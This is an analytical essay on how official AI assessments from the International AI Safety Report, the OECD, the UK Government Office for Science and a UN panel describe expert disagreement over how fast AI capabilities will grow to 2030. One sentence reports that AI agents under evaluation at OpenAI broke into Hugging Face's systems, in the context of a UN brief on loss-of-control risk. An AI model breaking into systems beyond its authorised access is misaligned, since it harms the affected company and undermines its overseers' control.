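# How official AI assessments present expert disagreement over rapid capability growth

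## The documents, their authors and the dispute over pace

Official AI assessments are reports in which experts, at the request of governments or international bodies, set out what researchers know about artificial intelligence, what it may soon be able to do and what could go wrong. Most cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. The main ones are the International AI Safety Report, a paper on AI trajectories from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a set of scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science, and the Preliminary Report of a scientific panel at the United Nations. The Safety Report and the UN report are consensus assessments, in which a commissioned group of experts states what the evidence shows in wording that its members or its chair accept.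 The OECD and UK documents are foresight exercises, in which officials consult experts and then describe several possible futures.

All of the assessments must address a disagreement among experts about how fast AI capabilities will grow between now and 2030. Some expect progress to stall or slow, some expect it to continue at its recent rate, and some expect it to speed up sharply once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. A government planning power supply, job training or safety rules would like to know which of these to prepare for. The writers cannot say, so they have to describe the disagreement instead, and how they describe it depends a good deal on who they are and what rules they work under.

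### Who commissions, writes and reviews the assessments

The Safety Report is the oldest of these documents. Governments asked for it at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were adding shorter Key Updates because one edition a year was too slow. The International AI Safety Report (2025) team issued the first update on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. The report's chair is Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

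A team of more than 30 people writes the text and makes no policy recommendations. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Australia nominated Liming Zhu of its national science agency (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers take up comments where they think it appropriate, so a government nominee can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide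 the secretariat.

According to its disclaimer, the Safety Report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", or of any individual writer, adviser or supporting government. Yet Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the whole text, including any parts he may disagree with. Its statements about the pace of AI are the team's summary of the research, and readers cannot treat them as any one contributor's forecast.

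The OECD paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, was published on the same day, 3 February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), who are OECD staff, reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, extrapolated past trends and used foresight methods to build four scenarios, from stalled progress to accelerating progress. Delegates from member governments commented, and the acknowledgements name nine delegations. It is a working paper, and according to its first page, it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, and the opinions are the authors' alone. However, Bengio and colleagues reprint the scenarios in shortened form as "OECD progress scenarios" and credit the OECD with developing them. A minister who reads them there will probably take them for the organisation's position. The analysis uses information up to October 2025, a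 cutoff that matters for the evidence on pace.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June, is written for officials in Whitehall. The office, which works for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, prepared the scenarios with the AI Security Institute, the science and technology department, and experts from academia and industry. McLean hopes that departments will use them as a shared baseline for planning. The document opens with the line "This is not a statement of policy" and does not assess how likely each scenario is. It also assumes no intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against each future. The office consulted over 70 experts for an earlier set of scenarios, from 2023. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* acknowledges that the rush to be ready for the Bletchley summit may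 have caused the office to miss evidence or perspectives.

The UN General Assembly created the newest of the bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by a resolution in August 2025. The panel has a mandate "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements" while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They first met in March 2026 and released their Preliminary Report on 1 July. The panel plans to release its first comprehensive report in 2027.

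The members claim a "broad consensus" for the content and add that no member is expected to endorse every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous". In June 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described an underlying tension between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence if they are to be believed. A broad-consensus clause eases that tension because 40 people from 37 countries can sign a text without settling every disagreement. However, readers cannot tell which points a member would decline to endorse, or how many members would decline.

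One more large assessment has appeared since October 2026. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the AI100 project published its third report on 10 November, with Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford as chair. Stanford University convenes the study every five years. No government commissions it, so it is not an official assessment, but its findings bear on the dispute.

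### The same names on several lists

The official documents agree that the pace of progress to 2030 is an open question. The four groups behind them are closely connected, so their agreement does not amount to four independent conclusions.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He is also one of nine outside experts whom Hobbs and colleagues thank for substantial contributions to the OECD paper. Six of the other eight, Álvaro Soto, Fredrik Heintz, Gopal Ramchurn, Nick Jennings, Stuart Russell and Susan Leavy, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. A seventh, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the AI Security Institute, which helps to run the report's secretariat. Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University is the only one of the nine with no connection to the Safety Report that appears in its lists of writers, senior advisers and staff. Two members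 of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also advise the Safety Report.

The documents draw on one another as well as sharing contributors. Hobbs and colleagues thank the Safety Report's writing team for discussions and input, and that team included the resulting scenarios in its own chapter on the future. The Government Office for Science cites the Safety Report for its account of what AI systems can do. The OECD paper and the Safety Report both state that stalled, slower, continued and accelerating progress are all plausible, but given this overlap, readers should count that as one judgement rather than two. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people have both the expertise and the time, and shared authors make it more likely that the documents use words in the same sense. The UN panel overlaps least with the others, as most of its 40 members are not on the Safety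 Report's lists.

People with sharply different expectations about AI worked on the 2026 Safety Report. The writing group includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who argued with his colleague Arvind Narayanan in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. It also includes Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, who has written at length about how AI systems that do AI research might cause an explosive rise in capability. The senior advisers include Narayanan; Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who expects only modest productivity gains from AI over ten years; and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about machines more intelligent than people.

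When Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree, those experts include their own contributors. This is reassuring because both camps had a chance to object to an unfair account of their position, but the list of contributors does not show how many lean each way or which sentences they argued over.

### How researchers measure the pace

Much of the argument is about one measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the working time a skilled person needs. Researchers assemble a set of tasks, establish how long skilled people take on each, and then test AI systems on the same tasks. The study that Bengio and colleagues use has 170 tasks, ranging from bug fixes that take minutes to software features that take days. AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which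 their success rate has dropped to the chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system may finish or fail in minutes.

The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For 2025, Bengio and colleagues give a horizon of 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. Horizons from two documents are comparable only if both use the same rate. Success also falls quickly as tasks get longer, and models that succeed half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeed less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks.

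Bengio and colleagues report that the horizon has doubled about every seven months for six years, and they project that it will reach several days by 2030 if that continues. The UN panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months. Over four years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 116, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 4,096.

### The gradual view and the fast view

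On the gradual view, capability growth will stay steady or slow down. Steady growth can still be fast, since a horizon that keeps doubling every seven months is growing exponentially. The main argument for this view is that progress requires things that better software can't supply by itself. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, which investors will pay only if revenue follows. High-quality text is finite. Experiments on large models take time, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running. Two findings in the 2026 assessments are consistent with this view. In a test of AI research engineering that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI agents beat people at two-hour tasks but succeeded less often than people at eight-hour tasks. The AI100 panel also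 concluded that building systems with ever more data and computing power is running into limits on both, according to the takeaways listed in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

On the fast view, growth will speed up sharply within years, mainly because of AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research. If each improvement makes the next one easier to find, progress compounds, and Bengio and colleagues accept that decades of progress could then happen in years. Supporters of this view can also cite the growth in the time horizon. Using figures from the evaluation organisation METR, the Government Office for Science puts it at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, both at roughly 50% success. Doubling every seven months from the Safety Report's 2.5 hours in 2025 would have given only about eight hours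 a year later. The UN panel's range of doubling times also supports the fast view, since the old seven-month figure is now at its slow end.

Neither set of findings settles the dispute. The fast view predicts a shorter doubling time, but heavier spending on computing power would also shorten it, even without a feedback loop. The Government Office for Science adds that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy in real work. The results on eight-hour tasks, which support the gradual view, came before the 12-hour figure, so newer systems may already do better. The AI100 panel, whose remark about limits fits the gradual view, also called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects as many surprises in the next five if that pace continues.

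The OECD paper covers evidence up to October 2025, while the UK government's scenarios include a figure from February 2026 that is several times higher. Some of the apparent difference in outlook between the two papers may be due to this gap in dates.

The dispute is also partly about how quickly AI will be put to use. People can agree on what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree on how much will have changed by then. Bengio and colleagues note that software developers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years to get regulatory approval and fit into clinics. Kapoor and Narayanan base much of their case on such delays. If a sentence about the "pace of AI" doesn't specify whether it means capability or use, the two camps will seem further apart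 on capability than they are.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and missing evidence

A statement that the future pace of AI is unclear can reflect three different situations, and the assessments often describe all three in the same words.

An expert who gives even odds on a sharp acceleration by 2030 is uncertain, whatever other experts think. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expressed low confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress.

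People who disagree may each be quite sure of their view. If ten experts all put the chance of acceleration at 50%, the average is the same as if five put it at 90% and five at 10%, but a policymaker should respond differently. In the first case, the experts agree, and the sensible course is to prepare for both outcomes. In the second, five experts believe the other five have missed or misjudged something, and it would be useful to bring them together to find out what it is.

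Bengio and colleagues list several gaps in the evidence where nobody has made the measurements that would help. The gap most relevant to the two views is how strongly AI research automation feeds back into further progress, where they find "minimal empirical understanding". For instance, nobody knows how much human oversight the process will need, or whether slow large-scale experiments would hold it back. A government can help fill these gaps by funding studies or requiring companies to report.

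A gap in the evidence is also not a finding of safety. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up this point in its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief does not predict a severe loss of human control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control either.

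The three situations affect one another. Missing evidence leaves room for disagreement, and an expert who learns that respected colleagues disagree may become less certain. More evidence does not always end a dispute, because people who start from different models of how technology develops can read the same chart in opposite ways. In the extreme case, which analysts call deep uncertainty, they cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. The Government Office for Science builds its scenarios on this idea and writes that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong for the pace of AI. Bengio and colleagues name indicators that governments could monitor to reduce the uncertainty, including tests on real-world tasks and the rate of algorithmic innovation. Some of the uncertainty that now looks deep may remain only because nobody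 has funded the measurements that would reduce it.

The 2026 Safety Report presents uncertainty, expert disagreement and mixed evidence in one short passage. It calls how much AI research automation will accelerate progress "unclear" in the heading, then turns to disagreement among experts in the first sentence. It later describes the empirical evidence as "mixed", warns that the available test leaves out real bottlenecks, and ends with the "extreme planning challenges" that "this uncertainty" creates for policymakers. Each statement is fair, but an official would respond to uncertainty by hedging, to disagreement by questioning the experts, and to mixed evidence by commissioning research. An official who reads only the heading cannot tell which of the three is meant.

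## Attributing views to "some experts" and "others"

The simplest way to report a disagreement among experts is to write that some believe one thing and others believe another. This method, attribution to groups, lets the writer avoid taking a side and doesn't require any expert to concede. The Safety Report has used it for views on the pace of AI since its interim edition of May 2024.

How much a policymaker learns from such a sentence depends on whether the writer specifies who holds the view, how many hold it, why they hold it, and what evidence would change their minds. Writers rarely include the last of these, though it is probably the most useful, because a government can look for that evidence. For example, "Some forecasters expect rain" includes none of this information, while "Seven of the nine forecasters on duty expect rain because the pressure is falling, and would withdraw the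 forecast if it rose by noon" includes all of it.

### The wording in 2024 and 2026

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) states that experts "variously support the possibility of" slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances in capability. Supporting a possibility is weaker than predicting it, and one person can support all three. Read literally, the sentence would be true of 75 contributors who all thought that nobody knows how fast capabilities will advance. The next sentence is more helpful because it identifies the dispute, which is whether more computing power, more data and better versions of existing methods will be enough for rapid progress, or whether it requires new research breakthroughs.

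The highlights at the front of the same summary have a sharper version: "Some experts think a slowdown of progress is by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". Here at least one group makes a prediction, but the two groups don't necessarily disagree. Someone who thinks a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome could also give extremely rapid progress a 5% chance, and so belong to both groups. The only clear disagreement is between people who expect a slowdown and people who think extremely rapid progress is likely, but the sentence groups the latter with people who think it is merely possible.

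An official who wants the sceptics' reasons has to turn to a section about 20 pages later. It lists abilities that the sceptics think current systems lack and larger models will not acquire, such as causal reasoning and common sense. This list could almost serve as a test of their view. Bengio also reported that, if trends continued, companies would be training some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest published in 2023. Bengio and his colleagues could have asked the sceptics which of the missing abilities would change their minds if a model of that size showed them. Instead, they observed that the opposing views are "not necessarily incompatible".

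In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "some expect that current training techniques will plateau" or that shortages of data and energy will hold back progress, while "others think that progress will accelerate further" because using AI in AI research could create feedback loops. The passage gives a reason alongside each group's view, which is an improvement on the 2024 highlights. The sentence about acceleration has two references and the sentence about a plateau has none, so readers can look up only who expects acceleration. The passage does not identify a separate group who expect progress to continue at its present rate, though this may well be the largest group.

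| Passage | Who | How many | Reason | What would change minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, highlights, 2024 | "Some experts", "other experts" | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Bengio, main summary, 2024 | "Experts" | Missing | The disputed question, in the next sentence | Missing |
| Bengio, section on coming years, 2024 | Unnamed researchers, with references | Missing | Present for both sides | Implied by the sceptics' list |
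| Bengio and colleagues, section on 2030, 2026 | "Some", "others", with references for acceleration only | Missing | One clause for each side | Missing here, though the section later lists indicators to monitor |

None of the passages indicates how many experts hold each view, though the writers give rough weights on other subjects. The interim edition cites "broad consensus" that current AI lacks the capabilities to escape human control, and "many economists" who expect new jobs to make up for lost ones. On the pace of AI, the writers presumably did not know the numbers or could not agree on a word for them. The closest they come is in the 2026 edition, which notes "little expert consensus" on which trajectory is most likely. That rules out near-unanimity, but it fits a split of 70 to 30 as well as 50 to 50.

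### Three panels with the same average

Suppose a ministry asks two panels of ten experts for the probability that AI progress will accelerate sharply by 2030. On the undecided panel, all ten answer 30%. On the split panel, five answer 5% and five answer 55%. The mean and median are 30% for both panels, but only the members of the split panel disagree.

Now a study appears with a result that every expert considers four times as likely if acceleration is coming as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each expert multiplies the odds of acceleration by four. On the undecided panel, odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, and every answer rises from 30% to 63%. On the split panel, the low answers rise from 5% to 17% and the high answers from 55% to 83%, for an average of 50%. The gap between the two halves of the split panel grows from 50 points to 66, even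 though all ten experts accept the evidence and use it correctly.

To help the split panel agree, the ministry needs evidence on whatever divides it. Suppose the experts disagree only about whether AI systems can speed up AI research even though large experiments still take months. Five are nearly certain that they can't, and five are nearly certain that they can. All of them agree that the chance of acceleration is about 5% if they can't and about 55% if they can. A study that answered the question would change five experts' estimates by about 50 percentage points and leave the other five estimates unchanged.

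The members of the undecided panel may see the matter in the same way but think both answers equally likely, which puts each of them at 30%, the average of 5% and 55%. The same study would then move all ten of them by 25 points, and they would probably ask for it. The members of the split panel are each confident of the result, so they may tell the minister that the study is a waste of money. But the minister can't tell which half is right and needs the answer just as much.

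On a lopsided panel, one expert answers 75% and nine answer 25%, and the average is again 30%. "Some experts expect acceleration, while others do not" is true of both this panel and the split one, so a reader who has only that sentence cannot tell whether the experts divide five to five or one to nine.

### Why writers use it anyway

One advantage of this technique is that the sentences are accurate as long as each view has a few serious supporters. Another is that it lets a divided group publish a report at all. The interim edition had 75 contributors, including nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. They had about six months, and they wrote in the summary that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". If the text had taken a side on the pace of AI, some of them would have had to accept a statement they thought was wrong, or leave.

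Attributing views to "some experts" and "others" at least avoids implying agreement that doesn't exist. The obvious alternative is a compromise statement, which can be worse. For the split panel, a statement that acceleration has a 30% chance would express a view that none of the ten experts holds.

Critics can reply that a sentence is hard to act on if it doesn't indicate how much support each view has. The writers can fairly answer that they don't know. A vote among contributors would measure the opinions of people whom governments and the chair had picked, partly for their diversity. For the interim edition, Bengio also excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, so a vote would have missed the people who were training the largest models. Also, ten experts who all rely on one paper do not amount to ten pieces of evidence. These are good reasons not to print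 a precise share, but weaker reasons to avoid "most" or "a few", which the same writers use elsewhere. They don't justify leaving it unclear whether "experts" means the contributors or the whole field.

A harder problem is that nobody is answerable for an anonymous view. In May 2024, some experts thought a slowdown by far most likely. By the Government Office for Science's figures, the time horizon then grew from minutes to hours within two years, so on that measure at least there was no slowdown. Those experts could still turn out to be right, since the 2024 sentence gives no date for the slowdown. But a minister who reads in 2026 that "some" expect a plateau can't find out whether these are the same people, or what they now think of their earlier forecast. Supporters of the fast view relied mainly on larger models and more data in 2024, while the 2026 passage bases their case on feedback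 from AI research. Readers cannot tell whether the same experts changed their argument or different experts took their place.

One argument for anonymity is that people speak more freely when they won't be quoted by name, particularly if they work for a government or an AI company. Another is that the Safety Report is meant to summarise research, not to record who holds which view. If the writers supply references for both sides, readers can identify some of the people who hold each view without contributors having to state their own views publicly.

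### How readers react to experts who disagree

The most common complaint about "some" and "others" is that they create false balance, a term from criticism of journalism for giving two sides equal room when almost all the experts are on one of them. Climate change is the standard example. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports a study at the university that found falsely balanced coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus.

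Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether exact numbers solve this problem. He recruited Americans online and showed each of them a statement about economics, together with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists were close to unanimous on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side.

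Among the 393 participants whose answers Koehler analysed, those who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists on the near-unanimous statements, even though the percentages on the same screen showed how far the economists agreed. They were also less likely to think that there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments changed little on the divided statements. Three experiments with film reviews gave similar results, with effects of 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations. The largest effect came when participants had to rate each comment before they judged the film, which made them pay attention to the comments.

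This is mildly reassuring on the question of AI's pace, because if experts really are divided, as Bengio and colleagues report, a sentence that gives each side equal space should not mislead readers much. But Koehler's participants had the percentages, and readers of the Safety Report do not. If the true split is lopsided, those readers have nothing to correct a false impression with. A phrase such as "a minority of experts" would help, though perhaps not completely, because Koehler cites earlier work by Kortenkamp and Basten in which participants still overestimated disagreement after reading that one expert held a minority view.

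These results are a limited guide to how officials read the Safety Report. The participants were members of the public who earned 25 cents each, and they read comments from individual experts, whereas an official reads about anonymous groups in a long scientific report. In the economics experiment, participants were more inclined to see enough agreement for policy when the agreeing economist's comment came first, averaging 3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale. The slower view comes first in both the 2024 highlights and the 2026 passage. However, order had no such effect on how much agreement participants saw among the economists, so this is weak evidence that the Safety Report's ordering sways readers.

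Disagreement can also change what readers think of the experts themselves. In a 1999 study, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people preferred advisers who agreed on something vague to advisers who were each precise but contradicted one another. He attributed this preference to a rule of thumb that advisers who contradict each other are less credible. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) reported similar results from French actuaries.

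Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, then put the question to 80 insurance professionals in the United States, most of them actuaries. Each priced insurance for homes against fire, flood and hurricane, where one damaged home would cost the insurer $100,000. Two modelling firms supplied the probability of damage. In one version, both firms gave 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the conflicting version, one firm was confident that the probability was 0.5% and the other that it was 2%.

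The average premium for one year was $1,281 when the firms agreed on 1%, $1,596 when they agreed on the range and $1,668 when they contradicted each other. Either kind of uncertainty raised the premium by 25% to 30%. The difference between the range and the conflict was not statistically significant. For fire, insurers charged about 8% less when the firms conflicted than when they agreed on the range. Cabantous and colleagues had predicted that insurers would charge more for conflict than for a range, but overall their data do not support that.

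Their results on trust are more useful here. For fire, every insurer thought both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms conflicted. For hurricanes, conflict made almost no difference, with 66% thinking the firms competent when they agreed and 69% when they conflicted. About half the insurers found it unusual for two firms to give the same precise figure for a hurricane. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers have long claims records for house fires and expect experts to converge, while hurricane estimates depend on climate models that naturally differ.

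Forecasting AI progress to 2030 is much more like forecasting a hurricane than road traffic, because the record is short and the models are in dispute. An official who knows this probably won't hold the disagreement against the experts, but one used to road-traffic statistics may decide that at least one camp doesn't understand the subject. A clause explaining the disagreement, like the ones Bengio and colleagues added in 2026, is an easy way to guard against this.

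Even a reader who trusts both camps may not simply average their estimates. *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) reports two experiments on how people combine such beliefs, which found violations of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Under that theory, a 30% chance should lead to the same choice however the experts arrived at it. Ministers might act differently on advice from the undecided panel and the split panel, so a report that omits which panel gave the advice may change their decision.

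### Signed dissents and joint statements

Intelligence agencies have the same problem, and those in the United States have long dealt with it by letting an agency put its name to a dissent. A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' joint judgement on a question such as another country's weapons programme. An agency that disagrees can state its own view in the text or a footnote.

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq shows what readers learn when a report names the dissenters. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both points. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge specialists, dissented on the tubes. In an unclassified paper released to the public that month,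 the CIA wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges but some believed they were for conventional weapons. This was accurate but left out the most important fact about the "some", that they included the people who knew most about centrifuges. After the invasion, American inspectors found no sign that Iraq had restarted the programme.

The interim edition of the Safety Report ends with a page headed "Differing views", where members of the Expert Advisory Panel could have their remaining objections noted. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, appears there. He thought the tone was too negative, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers, and he asked for more on societal impacts and human rights. He did not object to the report's account of the pace of AI. Bengio describes the offer as made to panel members and does not mention the writers and senior advisers,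 who include several of the best-known participants in the dispute. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no such page.

Signed dissent would be harder for scientists than for agencies. An agency has a standing duty to take a position and a large staff to support it. A scientist who dissents alone may annoy the government that nominated them or the company that employs them, and not signing a dissent does not prove that a person agrees. Dissents also record only disagreements, so readers have to work out how much the two sides agree on.

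*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Three of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with their opponents Kapoor and Narayanan. The five agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger general systems exist, and that such systems would be far from normal if companies deployed them soon. They expect AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks before long, but think it may still fail at everyday tasks. They also want governments to get better at tracking the industry. They still disagree mainly about whether, and how soon, the stronger systems will arrive.

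Attributing views only to "some experts" and "others" doesn't show policymakers what evidence would help show which camp is right. Both camps predict high benchmark scores, so a ministry that waits for higher scores will learn very little about which is right. It would do better to watch for things on which their predictions differ, such as how much AI research speeds up when AI systems do more of it.

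The statement is limited because its five writers speak only for themselves, and none represents the experts who think progress will stall. A joint statement also needs opponents who are willing to spend time on each other's arguments, and an official body cannot count on finding them. In this case, though, Bengio could ask Kapoor, Narayanan and Davidson, who all worked on the 2026 Safety Report, for a signed page on AI research automation.

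## Ranges without a central estimate

Instead of sorting experts into camps, writers can give a range. Everyone whose own estimate falls between two and six can accept "two to six times a year", so the writer doesn't have to take a side. Policymakers will probably find a range more useful than "some experts" and "others". But without a central estimate, readers have to guess whether values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends. They also have to guess how the writer arrived at the ends, and there are at least four possibilities.

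### Four things a range can be

A statistical interval comes from fitting a model to data. The usual kind is a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples if the model is right. The same calculation almost always gives a central estimate, and more data normally makes the interval narrower.

The spread of published estimates runs from the lowest figure in the literature to the highest, with no probability attached. A single outlying paper can double its width, and a new study cannot narrow it unless the writer excludes an older one.

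The spread of experts' best guesses measures how much they disagree, not how uncertain they are. All ten members of the undecided panel in the previous section put the chance of acceleration at 30%, so their range would have no width, even though none of them knew what would happen. The split panel's range would be "5% to 55%", although none of its members gave a value in between.

An envelope is a range containing every value that the evidence does not exclude. The OECD describes one when it judges that anything from stalled to accelerating progress is plausible by 2030. An envelope gives no reason to treat its midpoint as more likely than any other value, so a ministry should check that its plans would work at both extremes. With a statistical interval, a ministry can plan for the centre and take precautions against the extremes.

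In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. They conclude that energy will probably not limit the growth of computing power this decade, because the infrastructure being built in the United States is probably enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts. That conclusion is reasonable if most of the probability lies below 10 gigawatts, but it doesn't follow if the range is an envelope that doesn't show which values are more likely. An official planning power stations cannot tell which kind of range it is.

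### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic progress is the rate at which AI developers reduce the computing power needed to reach the same performance. Bengio and colleagues put it at two to six times a year, but they describe that range in three different ways. They present it as a projection in the key points at the head of their section on 2030, and as the historical record according to "a 2024 study" in the main text. They give a central estimate only near the end, in a paragraph on challenges for policymakers, where they write that studies suggest a rate of about three times a year and cannot rule out rates from two to six.

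The 2024 study is almost certainly by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, because the numbers match. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, on standard tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Then they fitted a formula for the prediction error $L$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

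Here $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the amount of training text, $Y$ is the date of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. As $Y$ rises, the error falls even if $N$ and $D$ stay the same, so a later researcher can match an old result with a smaller model and less text. The model size needed to match a given result halves every $\alpha \ln 2 / a$ years, and the amount of text needed halves every $\beta \ln 2 / b$ years. Computing power is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two savings multiply.

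With this formula, the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The Safety Report's "two to six" is therefore a rounded statistical interval from a study that also had a central estimate. Anson Ho, one of the study's two first authors, was in the Safety Report's writing group, so the group almost certainly knew of that estimate.

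The central estimate matters because small differences in an annual rate grow quickly when they compound.

| Improvement per year | Where the rate comes from | Reduction in computing power after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Lower end in the Safety Report | 16 times |
| 2.7 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | About 53 times |
| 3 times | The Safety Report's later paragraph | 81 times |
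| 4 times | Midpoint of "two to six" | 256 times |
| 6 times | Upper end in the Safety Report | About 1,300 times |

A reader who sees only the range may well take its midpoint, fourfold a year, and expect about three times as much progress by 2030 as a reader who finds the later paragraph. The midpoint also depends on the units. If Bengio and colleagues had given the range as halving times in months, the midpoint would have been 9.4 months, which implies only about a 34-fold reduction over four years.

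Bengio and colleagues write that if progress continues at the upper end of the range, a sixfold reduction each year, models could achieve equivalent capabilities with "10-100x less compute by 2030". This can't be right, because at that rate the reduction passes 100 times after about two years and seven months and reaches about 1,300 times after four years. A reduction of 10 to 100 times over four years corresponds to 1.8 to 3.2 times a year, from just below the lower end of the range to just above the central estimate.

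The claim is still wrong if the years are counted differently. The same section has training compute growing fivefold a year, and gives the increase by 2030 as 125-fold in one place and about 3,000-fold in another, apparently counting three and five years of growth. A sixfold annual reduction would still compound to 216-fold over three years and 7,776-fold over five. The warning about the fastest case therefore describes something close to the ordinary case. If the upper end turned out to be true, a regulator who had prepared for a 100-fold reduction as the worst case would have underestimated it by a factor of 13, on the four-year calculation.

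If a law covers any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a model that worries the government takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, developers could build an equally capable model without exceeding the threshold once efficiency had improved tenfold. That would take 3.3 years at the lower rate, 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, and 1.3 years at the upper rate. A government that reviews the law every three years would be in time only at the lower rate.

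"Two to six" is also too narrow to serve as outer bounds. The interval depends on one of about 90 formulas that Ho and colleagues tried. When they pooled the ten that predicted best, the central estimate hardly moved, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which is equivalent to 1.6 to 256 times a year. Few people would believe 256, but the study doesn't rule out rates a little above six or a little below two.

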